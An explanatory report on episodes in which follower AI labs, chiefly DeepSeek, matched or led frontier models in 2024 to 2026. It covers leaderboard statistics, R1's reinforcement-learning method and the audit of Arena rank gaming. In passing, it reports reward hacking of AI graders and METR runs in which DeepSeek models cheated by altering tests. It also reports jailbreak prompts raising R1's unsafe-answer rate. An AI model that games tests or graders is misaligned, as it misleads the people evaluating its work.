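# When follower AI labs matched or led the frontier, 2024 to 2026

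## What it means for a follower to match or lead the frontier

Large language models are AI systems that companies train on huge collections of text and offer as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Between 2024 and 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, built most of the models that ranked as the world's best. Several times, a lab that usually trailed them, most often a Chinese one, released a model that matched theirs or took first place on a well-known ranking.

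People say the lab "caught up" in all these episodes, but a model can top a ranking of chat answers and still be poor at mathematics, and it can hold first place for a year or for a few days. Making such a claim precise requires knowing what the model led in, on which dates its lead began and ended, whether the result held in tests that the developer did not run, and how much the model's performance depended on the outputs of the models it caught up with.

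### The frontier and its followers

The frontier is the best performance that any model has shown at a given date. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, uses the word in much the same way, for the most capable models available at the time. But labs sometimes hold models back, so the best model may not be publicly available. In early April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put that model at about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of more than fifty tests. The best publicly available model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scores 157.9. A lab whose model scored between the two would have led the public frontier while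 trailing Mythos Preview. Most rankings cover only public models, so a follower that ranks first is nearly always first among public models.

A follower lab is one whose best model trailed the frontier before the release in question. A lab from any country can be a follower on one date and a leader on another. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and before late 2022 most observers regarded Google as the leader in AI research. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google spent years catching up. By December 2025 the roles had reversed. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 had done so well that OpenAI's chief executive ordered staff to drop other projects and improve ChatGPT. By July 2026 Google had slipped again, at least on one widely read index, where scaling01 found it behind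 the leading Chinese labs.

xAI and Meta have been followers too. In April 2026, xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta, which scored 148.9 on Epoch AI's ECI, and Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6. Both scored below GPT-5.4 Pro. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, released V4 Pro the same month, and it scored 149.7, slightly above Grok 4.3 Beta.

A lead, in the strict sense, is first place on a named ranking by more than the margin of error, with a known start and end. A match is a score within that margin, or a mixed result in which the model equals the best on some tests and falls short on others. Many first places are matches by this definition. In June 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but the confidence interval around each score was more than ten points wide, so the scores don't show which model was better.

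### Three kinds of ranking

Followers have claimed their leads on blind votes, on single benchmarks and on composite indexes.

The best-known ranking by blind vote is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models picked by the site, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of these votes, explains that hiding the names prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model must have at least 1,000 votes and be available to the public, or about to be, before it appears on the leaderboard. Developers may first test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels. The votes measure preference,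 which can depend on an answer's length and layout as well as on whether it is right.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as competition problems in mathematics or faults to repair in real software. In an agentic benchmark, the model acts over many steps with tools, for instance by editing code or searching the web. Developers publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model and usually run the tests themselves. In Luong's survey of five leading Chinese labs, the high scores of four are self-reported. American labs do this too. OpenAI first responded to Gemini 3 by saying that its next model had beaten Gemini in internal evaluations. Self-reported scores can make a model look better than it is even if nobody cheats, because the developer decides which tests to show, how long the model may reason, which tools it gets and how many attempts count. If the questions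 are public, they may also be in the training data. A held-out benchmark avoids this by keeping its questions private.

A composite index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. The most often quoted is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs every model itself under the same conditions. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index uses nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge). One of the nine has 657 held-out tasks that imitate office work across several business apps.

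Artificial Analysis chooses its index's weights by judgement and changes them. Version 4.1, in use in June 2026, gave 20% of the total to a single test of professional tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to scaling01's count, agent work and short coding problems together made up 58% of the index that summer, which made it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. For the ECI, Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability, instead of setting weights by hand. The choice of index can change which lab ranks first. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro in the same month that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 nearly five points above any other lab's best model.

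Even people who judge these claims carefully can lose track of what a model led on. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. The report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explained the forecast, ruling out "a narrow subtask win" and calling for a result that covered broad capability. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the forecast a hit because Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development board. It added that this was a lead on one task board and not overall supremacy, which made the forecast a miss by the report's earlier standard.

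### What an Arena score means

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head contests. It uses logistic regression to find the set of strengths, one per AI model, that best fits all the votes. Even two models that were never paired can be compared through the opponents they share. Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic".

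Only the difference between two scores carries information. If one model stands D points above another, its expected share of the votes between them, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model rated 48 points above another should win about 57% of the votes between them and lose 43%, since 10^(−48/400) is about 0.759 and 1/1.759 is 0.569. The higher model's expected share is 51.4% at a difference of 10 points, close to a coin toss, and 91% at 400 points.

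In April 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. It gave Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The 2.7% probably came from dividing the 39-point difference by 1,464. But a percentage of an Arena score is meaningless, because the score includes an arbitrary 1,000 points. By the formula, a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That preference is mild, though real if enough people have voted.

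A thousand votes against an equally strong opponent determine a model's win rate to within about three percentage points either way, or roughly 22 Arena points. A newcomer's lead of 10 or 15 points can therefore be luck, so Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's raw rank. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Suppose the top-ranked model scores 1,500, give or take 8, and another scores 1,490, give or take 7. Their intervals, 1,492 to 1,508 and 1,483 to 1,497, overlap, so either model could be the true number one and the two are tied.

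### Why leads end when they do

How long a model leads depends as much on when competitors release better models as on its own quality. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and requiring a larger increase would lengthen some of these leads. Still, a follower that took first place in this period could expect to lose it within a couple of months, even if its model performed as well as promised.

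Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 with an ECI of 153.4, the highest until then. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a new reasoning model would follow the next week, as Goldman reported. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December and scored 153.8, or 154.7 in its more expensive Pro version. Google had been first for 23 days. The new model's lead over Gemini was well within the margin of error, and if OpenAI had waited until early January, Gemini would have led for twice as long.

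Leaders can also deliberately speed up their releases. After DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* (2025), he added, "we will pull up some releases". By 2026 there was hardly a gap between new models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists at least fourteen additions to the web-development board in September 2026, including new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

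### Distillation and fast following

What a follower owes to the leaders depends on whether it learned from them through distillation or fast following. Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs or judgments. Fast following is reproducing a leader's published or visible methods and product ideas, without necessarily using its models' outputs.

Suppose a leading lab releases a model that solves hard mathematics problems by first writing out a long chain of reasoning. A rival is fast following if it reads the announcement, guesses that the leader rewarded its model for correct final answers, and trains its own model the same way on problems with known answers. Distillation is when a rival sends, say, 100,000 problems to the leader's model and trains its own model to reproduce the worked solutions. It also includes cases where the rival's model writes the solutions and the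 leader's model only marks them, provided the marks are then used to train the rival's model. scaling01 counts this kind of judging by a stronger model as distillation, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes it among the practices the company objects to.

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to a family of smaller models. The dispute is over training on a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

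A follower lab can catch up by rebuilding a method itself or by training on a stronger model's answers. Rebuilding the method shows that the lab has the skill to develop it further. If the lab relies on a stronger model's answers, it is harder to see how it would pull far ahead in general ability, though it might well pass that model on a narrow task by adding training of its own. A lab can do both at once, and how much each contributed is then open to dispute.

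### Why most followers release their weights

Most of the follower models in these episodes are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. A fully open-source release would also include the code and the training data. A closed model is available only through its developer's app or paid interface.

Luong offers several reasons why Chinese labs released their model weights for free. Free weights spread quickly, and wide use brings feedback and improvements. By March 2026 outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, so a lab gives up less revenue by giving its model away. Labs can also build on one another's published advances, which helps when American export controls make advanced chips scarce. Luong leaves open whether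 the labs really prefer this approach or adopted it because of their constraints.

Individual companies' behaviour fits a commercial explanation, in which a lab publishes weights when it needs users and keeps them when it has something to sell. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the Chinese search company Baidu began with closed models and later turned to releasing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but then offered Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba opened most of the Qwen family but kept the large Qwen3-Max closed. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it was weaker than the closed GPT-5 launched two days later, with an ECI of 140.6 compared with 150.0.

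Open weights also make a follower's claims easier to check. Any outside group with enough hardware can run the published model on tests it chooses, and the developer cannot quietly replace the version that produced the score.

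## DeepSeek R1 and the quick adoption of reasoning models, late 2024 to early 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and released an early version called o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits o1's performance to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o.

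OpenAI explained little about how it had done this. Its charts showed o1's accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning, but the announcement left out the algorithm, the training questions and the rewards. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the rest. Competitors could learn that the method worked and roughly what kind it was, but had to work out the details themselves.

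### The first Chinese replies

On 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its website. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model matched o1-preview on the AIME and on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Users could read the model's reasoning as it appeared. A forum post that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged the model stronger than o1-preview at mathematics, similar at coding and weaker at other tasks. Its writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think.

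A week later Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called "clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on reasoning in o1". It was small enough for people to run on their own computers. Alibaba reported that it scored 50% on the AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, and 65.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. The Decoder wrote that the model could switch between languages, get caught in loops, and struggle with tasks that need common sense.

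These models were previews, and they roughly matched OpenAI's preview of o1. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. On 20 January 2025, 46 days later, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, a free app and a technical report, and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" (DeepSeek, 2025).

### Training R1-Zero on answers a program can check

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two reasoning models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) but had not yet been trained as an assistant. For the experimental one, R1-Zero, they skipped the usual step of having the model imitate worked solutions. Instead, they gave it hard questions and used a program to mark its answers.

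The program checked mathematics problems by comparing the model's final answer with the known one, and programming problems by running the model's code against a set of tests. A correct mathematics answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model earned a further reward for placing its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. It also did not use a second AI model to grade answers, because in long training runs a model tends to exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

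The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), was one that DeepSeek's own researchers had proposed. The model answers each question several times (16 times for R1-Zero), and GRPO gives every answer an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

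If three of the four answers are right, each right one gets only 0.58, so a rare success on a hard question counts three times as much as a routine success on an easy one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions the model sometimes gets right, and a base model good enough to occasionally get them right by chance.

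GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from an earlier version of it. Its main attraction is that it needs less memory and computation than PPO, the standard algorithm. PPO uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward a half-finished answer will earn. These predictions are poor when the model may revise its reasoning later in the answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a small model, PPO nearly caught up once they had tuned it carefully, so GRPO seems to have saved effort and memory more than it improved the best achievable results.

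R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, which took a little more than eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as a model developing reasoning strategies on its own. This is true in that the team gave it no worked solutions at this stage, but they also note that V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including step-by-step reasoning. Score and answer length also both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model already had but rarely used.

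### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning, produced text that was hard to read, and wrote poorly on anything other than problems with definite answers. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in several stages meant to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability and fix these problems.

The team began with a few thousand examples of written reasoning. R1-Zero produced the solutions, and a filter kept those that were correct and readable. DeepSeek's V3 chat model then rewrote them in a more natural style, and people checked the results. After training V3-Base to imitate these examples, the team ran reinforcement learning much as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.

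Next the improved model answered a large set of questions, and the team kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. It then trained V3-Base again on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable questions with ordinary requests, which have no answer key. In this round DeepSeek did use AI models to judge helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

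The AIME score fell to 59.0% after training on the small starting set, then rose to 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8%. The larger gain was in how pleasant the model was to use. On AlpacaEval, an automated test in which another AI model compares answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. But on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of that science test, R1 scored 71.5%, down from R1-Zero's 75.8%.

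### R1's scores beside o1's

The comparison below uses the 17 December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
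| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

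*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article, counted R1 ahead on five of eleven measures, but its leads on AIME, MATH-500, Codeforces and SWE-bench are so narrow that they are effectively ties. The AIME lead, for example, amounts to about a tenth of one question on a fifteen-question paper. R1 has a reasonable claim to a win only on LiveCodeBench.

R1's losses were larger. It trailed by 4 points in graduate-level science, 8 in code editing and 17 on obscure facts. Even GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, beat R1 on obscure facts, with 38.2%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can't teach a model facts it didn't learn from its original training text, so this gap reflects DeepSeek's base model more than its new method. The code-editing gap has a different explanation. Guo and colleagues write that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering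 because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

All these tests were public, so some of the questions, or paraphrases of them, could have been in the training data. DeepSeek addressed this in the supplement to its later *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). On the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. DeepSeek's V3 chat model, built on the same base as R1, solved about 22%. R1 could therefore solve new problems, and most of that ability came from the new training.

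R1 also tied with o1 in Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model from Google in the version of the ranking that adjusts for the length and layout of answers. R1 was also far cheaper than o1, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*.

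### How long the match lasted

R1 matched the public frontier in reasoning but did not lead it. If unreleased models count, R1 trailed the frontier, because OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month earlier and was still preparing it for release.

R1 matched the best public models only briefly. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small version of o3, on 31 January, eleven days after R1. In the 2026 newsletter essay *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judges that within two weeks of R1's release it was very clear that the American labs were still ahead. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed on 24 February and the full o3 on 16 April.

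R1 may never have matched the frontier on longer practical work. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, tested four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models in mid-2025. It ran each model as an agent eight times on each of 131 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and also used a set of much shorter tasks. From the results it estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

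| Model | Released | Time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 22 October 2024 | 29 min | 13–58 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 min | 18–82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18 min | 9–35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 min | 14–51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 54 min | 28–89 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92 min | 46–169 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 31 min | 13–64 |

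METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 had about the same autonomous capabilities as the frontier models of late 2024. R1-0528, an update to R1 released six weeks after o3, had a third of o3's time horizon. The margins of error are wide, and the figures may somewhat understate the DeepSeek models' abilities, because METR spent only about one working day per model on improving its performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models. METR also used an AI monitor to catch runs in which a model cheated, for instance by altering the tests, and scored those runs zero. It confirmed 15 such attempts by R1-0528 and 2 by R1, too few to change the result much.

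The new training method improved performance on these tasks much less than on mathematics. R1 scored 80% on the 2024 AIME, compared with V3's 39%, but its time horizon was only about 50% longer than V3's. This is roughly what one would expect, since R1 was trained on short problems with checkable answers and, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, could not yet use tools such as search engines.

R1 was still a large step up from earlier follower-lab models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had a time horizon of about five minutes, the same as the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

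### Why the episode looked larger than it was

In late January 2025 DeepSeek's app became a sensation and technology shares fell sharply. Many people concluded that China had caught up at almost no cost.

The second belief came largely from a figure of about six million dollars for training V3. As thezvi points out, people compared the computing cost of one model with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, which also cover staff, failed experiments and running the service for customers. DeepSeek did spend less on a like-for-like basis, but the difference was far smaller than this comparison suggested. The $294,000 that Guo and colleagues later gave for R1 is also only part of the cost. It covers 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each, and excludes the base model and earlier trials on a smaller one.

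Investors who sold shares in chipmakers were betting that cheaper models would need fewer chips. thezvi thinks they will increase demand for chips, since anyone who wants to run R1 has to buy chips, and when something becomes cheaper people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. The investors had a point that a more efficient lab needs less hardware to get the same result, but they assumed labs would stop at that result, when labs plainly intended to go further.

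The app also helped because it was free, well designed, and showed the model's reasoning in full, which few users had seen before. OpenAI had a lead to protect when it hid o1's reasoning, while DeepSeek, as a follower, had little to lose by showing R1's. The visible reasoning made R1 fascinating to watch, and thezvi argues that it also led people to overestimate the model.

R1 was also lucky in its timing, because it came out just before a series of American releases, when a comparison of public models most favored DeepSeek. DeepSeek added to this advantage by releasing R1 almost as soon as it was usable, with less safety work than its rivals did. In DeepSeek's own tests, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards raised the share of unsafe answers from 25% to 86% for R1 and from 9% to 12% for o1. A filter in DeepSeek's online service brought R1's share down to 4%, but people who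 download the weights don't get the filter. If a leading lab holds its models back for testing and a follower doesn't, the gap between their public models is smaller than the gap between the best models each has built.

### Is fast adoption a capability?

thezvi's overall estimate is that DeepSeek was about eight months behind at the time and had matched some important features sooner by fast following. One can accept that and still think R1 deserved much of the attention it got. OpenAI had published some charts and a general description. Within about four months DeepSeek had a working method, a model that equalled o1 at competition mathematics, and a report detailed enough for others to build on. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes one researcher who called R1 "quite influential" among people working on reinforcement learning for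 language models. A lab that can absorb each new method this quickly will never be far behind on anything it can learn from an announcement, and for many customers a cheap model a few months behind is good enough. OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek also trained on its models' outputs would, if correct, make the feat smaller.

Followers may not match the next method as quickly, or the same method at a larger scale. Making something work is much easier once another lab has shown that it can work, because the follower doesn't have to test all the ideas that fail. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also at an early stage in January 2025, when a few hundred chips were enough, and thezvi expected DeepSeek's shortage of computing power to hurt more as the leaders scaled the method up.

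METR's measurements loosely fit that expectation. R1 reached a time horizon of 27 minutes about three months after the frontier first did, and R1-0528 reached 31 minutes almost six months after the frontier had passed that level. The margins of error are wide enough that the apparent widening of the gap could be noise, but these figures show no sign that DeepSeek was catching up.

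## First places won by user votes: chat, image and video rankings

R1's tie for first place on Arena was consistent with its results in mathematics. For several other follower labs, user votes did not match test results. Between October 2024 and April 2025, 01.AI, xAI and Meta each announced a high place in Arena's chat ranking, but nobody outside Meta could download the model that had earned the company its place.

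### Yi-Lightning, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick

The Chinese start-up 01.AI launched Yi-Lightning on 16 October 2024. The model first ranked sixth on the Arena, according to the company's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). At the launch, the founder, Kai-Fu Lee, stressed that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-4o, and TMTPost put his conclusion in a headline, *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). The five months run from 13 May 2024, the date of the GPT-4o version that Yi-Lightning passed, to the launch. This is a reasonable backward-looking measure of the gap, but it doesn't show how long 01.AI would have needed to reach the frontier of October. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, and five models ranked above Yi-Lightning.

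xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did reach first place. It announced Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and xAI put the computing power behind it at ten times that of earlier leading models. An early version, which competed on Arena under the name Chocolate, scored 1,402. According to Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk's xAI takes aim at OpenAI*, no model had reached 1,400 before. The previous leader, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 1,385, GPT-4o had 1,377 and o1 had 1,353. A lead of 17 points means that voters should prefer Grok 3 to Gemini about 52% of the time.

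xAI had first place to itself for about two weeks. On 4 March OpenAI's GPT-4.5 entered the ranking at the top, and an updated Grok 3 tied with it, as Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended the tie. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a newsletter article, gives its score as 1,437, compared with 1,406 for a new version of GPT-4o and 1,402 for Grok 3. New leaders are usually barely ahead, and Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* counted this as the second-biggest jump at the top in Arena's history.

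Grok 3 did less well on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than on Arena. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page gives it a score of 138, and GPT-4.5, which it tied with on Arena, has 136. OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 141, although it was 49 points below Grok 3 on Arena. o1's long reasoning helps with the hard problems in Epoch AI's tests and probably matters less for the everyday requests of Arena's visitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best by both measures. It has an ECI of 144, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)* page ranks it first among the models out at the time.

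Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025 and advertised that one of its models, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on Arena. The ranked model was a special version labelled "experimental", and Meta published the weights of a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena called the special version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests for inspection and added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

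In podcast remarks that Willison quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. He said the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. Zuckerberg had a motive to play down a ranking in which his released model did poorly, but his account agrees with Arena's that a lab could raise its rank a long way by tuning a model for Arena's voters.

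### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Three weeks after the Maverick episode, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena. They combined several datasets covering two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and wrote that the study grew out of their frustration at how seldom Arena showed one of those models to voters.

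Their best-known finding is that developers could enter unreleased models anonymously, see the scores and publish only the ones they liked. Singh and colleagues sampled contests from the site and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on Arena's separate board for questions about images. Google had ten private versions between January and March, and academic labs had none.

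Publishing the best of many scores raises a model's rank even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a lab tests ten identical copies of a model with 1,000 votes each, against opponents of about the same strength. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the lab gains about 17 points by reporting only that one. With 27 copies, the expected gain is about 22 points, which is more than Grok 3's lead when it took first place.

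Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is noise. It is, but a lab that keeps the higher of two noisy scores still benefits. LMArena's stronger objection concerns a simulation in which Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from ten versions at about 100 points in one passage, and the gain from twenty at about 50 in another. These figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, and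 LMArena pointed out that the researchers chose that amount themselves.

LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate is about right if the gain comes from luck alone. The gain shrinks as new votes arrive after release. If a model's score is 14 points too high after its first 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes reduce the error in the combined score to 1.4 points.

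The two sides disagree more about versions that are not identical. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good ranking should help labs find their best one. But the version that Arena's visitors like best may be no better at anything else, as with Maverick. New votes don't correct for that, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

### Style and training data

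Some of those tastes are for an answer's length and layout. Arena adjusts for such features by adding them to the regression that produces the scores. The regression estimates how many votes each feature attracts by itself, and those votes no longer count towards the model's strength. In May 2026 Arena used the same method to adjust for two biases it had found in a new source of votes, contests that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. Visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to.

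An adjustment like this works only for features that Arena can measure, and a confident or flattering tone is harder to correct for. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions, not how well it handles long tasks with real consequences. That conclusion seems too sweeping, given that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both Arena and the ECI, but it may well explain why Maverick's special version ranked so high.

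The questions are unrepresentative too. Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, and a 12,000-character limit excludes long documents. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Cohere's models also received 7.3% of their December 2024 Arena prompts again, word for word, in January, so a lab that has seen one month's prompts has probably seen some of the next month's.

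To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from Arena. They tested the copies on 500 hard prompts that Arena had published, and GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena's hard prompts | MMLU (general academic knowledge) |
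|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena replied that a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge is different from Arena, where people vote on new questions. Scores on this set closely track Arena's ranking across models in general, but they might track it less closely for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena's data raises a model's Arena score, but it can't show by how much.

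Labs received unequal shares of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, partly because Arena showed their models more often. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said the study put open models at only 8.8% of the data when the true figure was 40.9%. This dispute is mostly about definitions. The study counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only open weights (29.7%), and the two add up to 38.6%.

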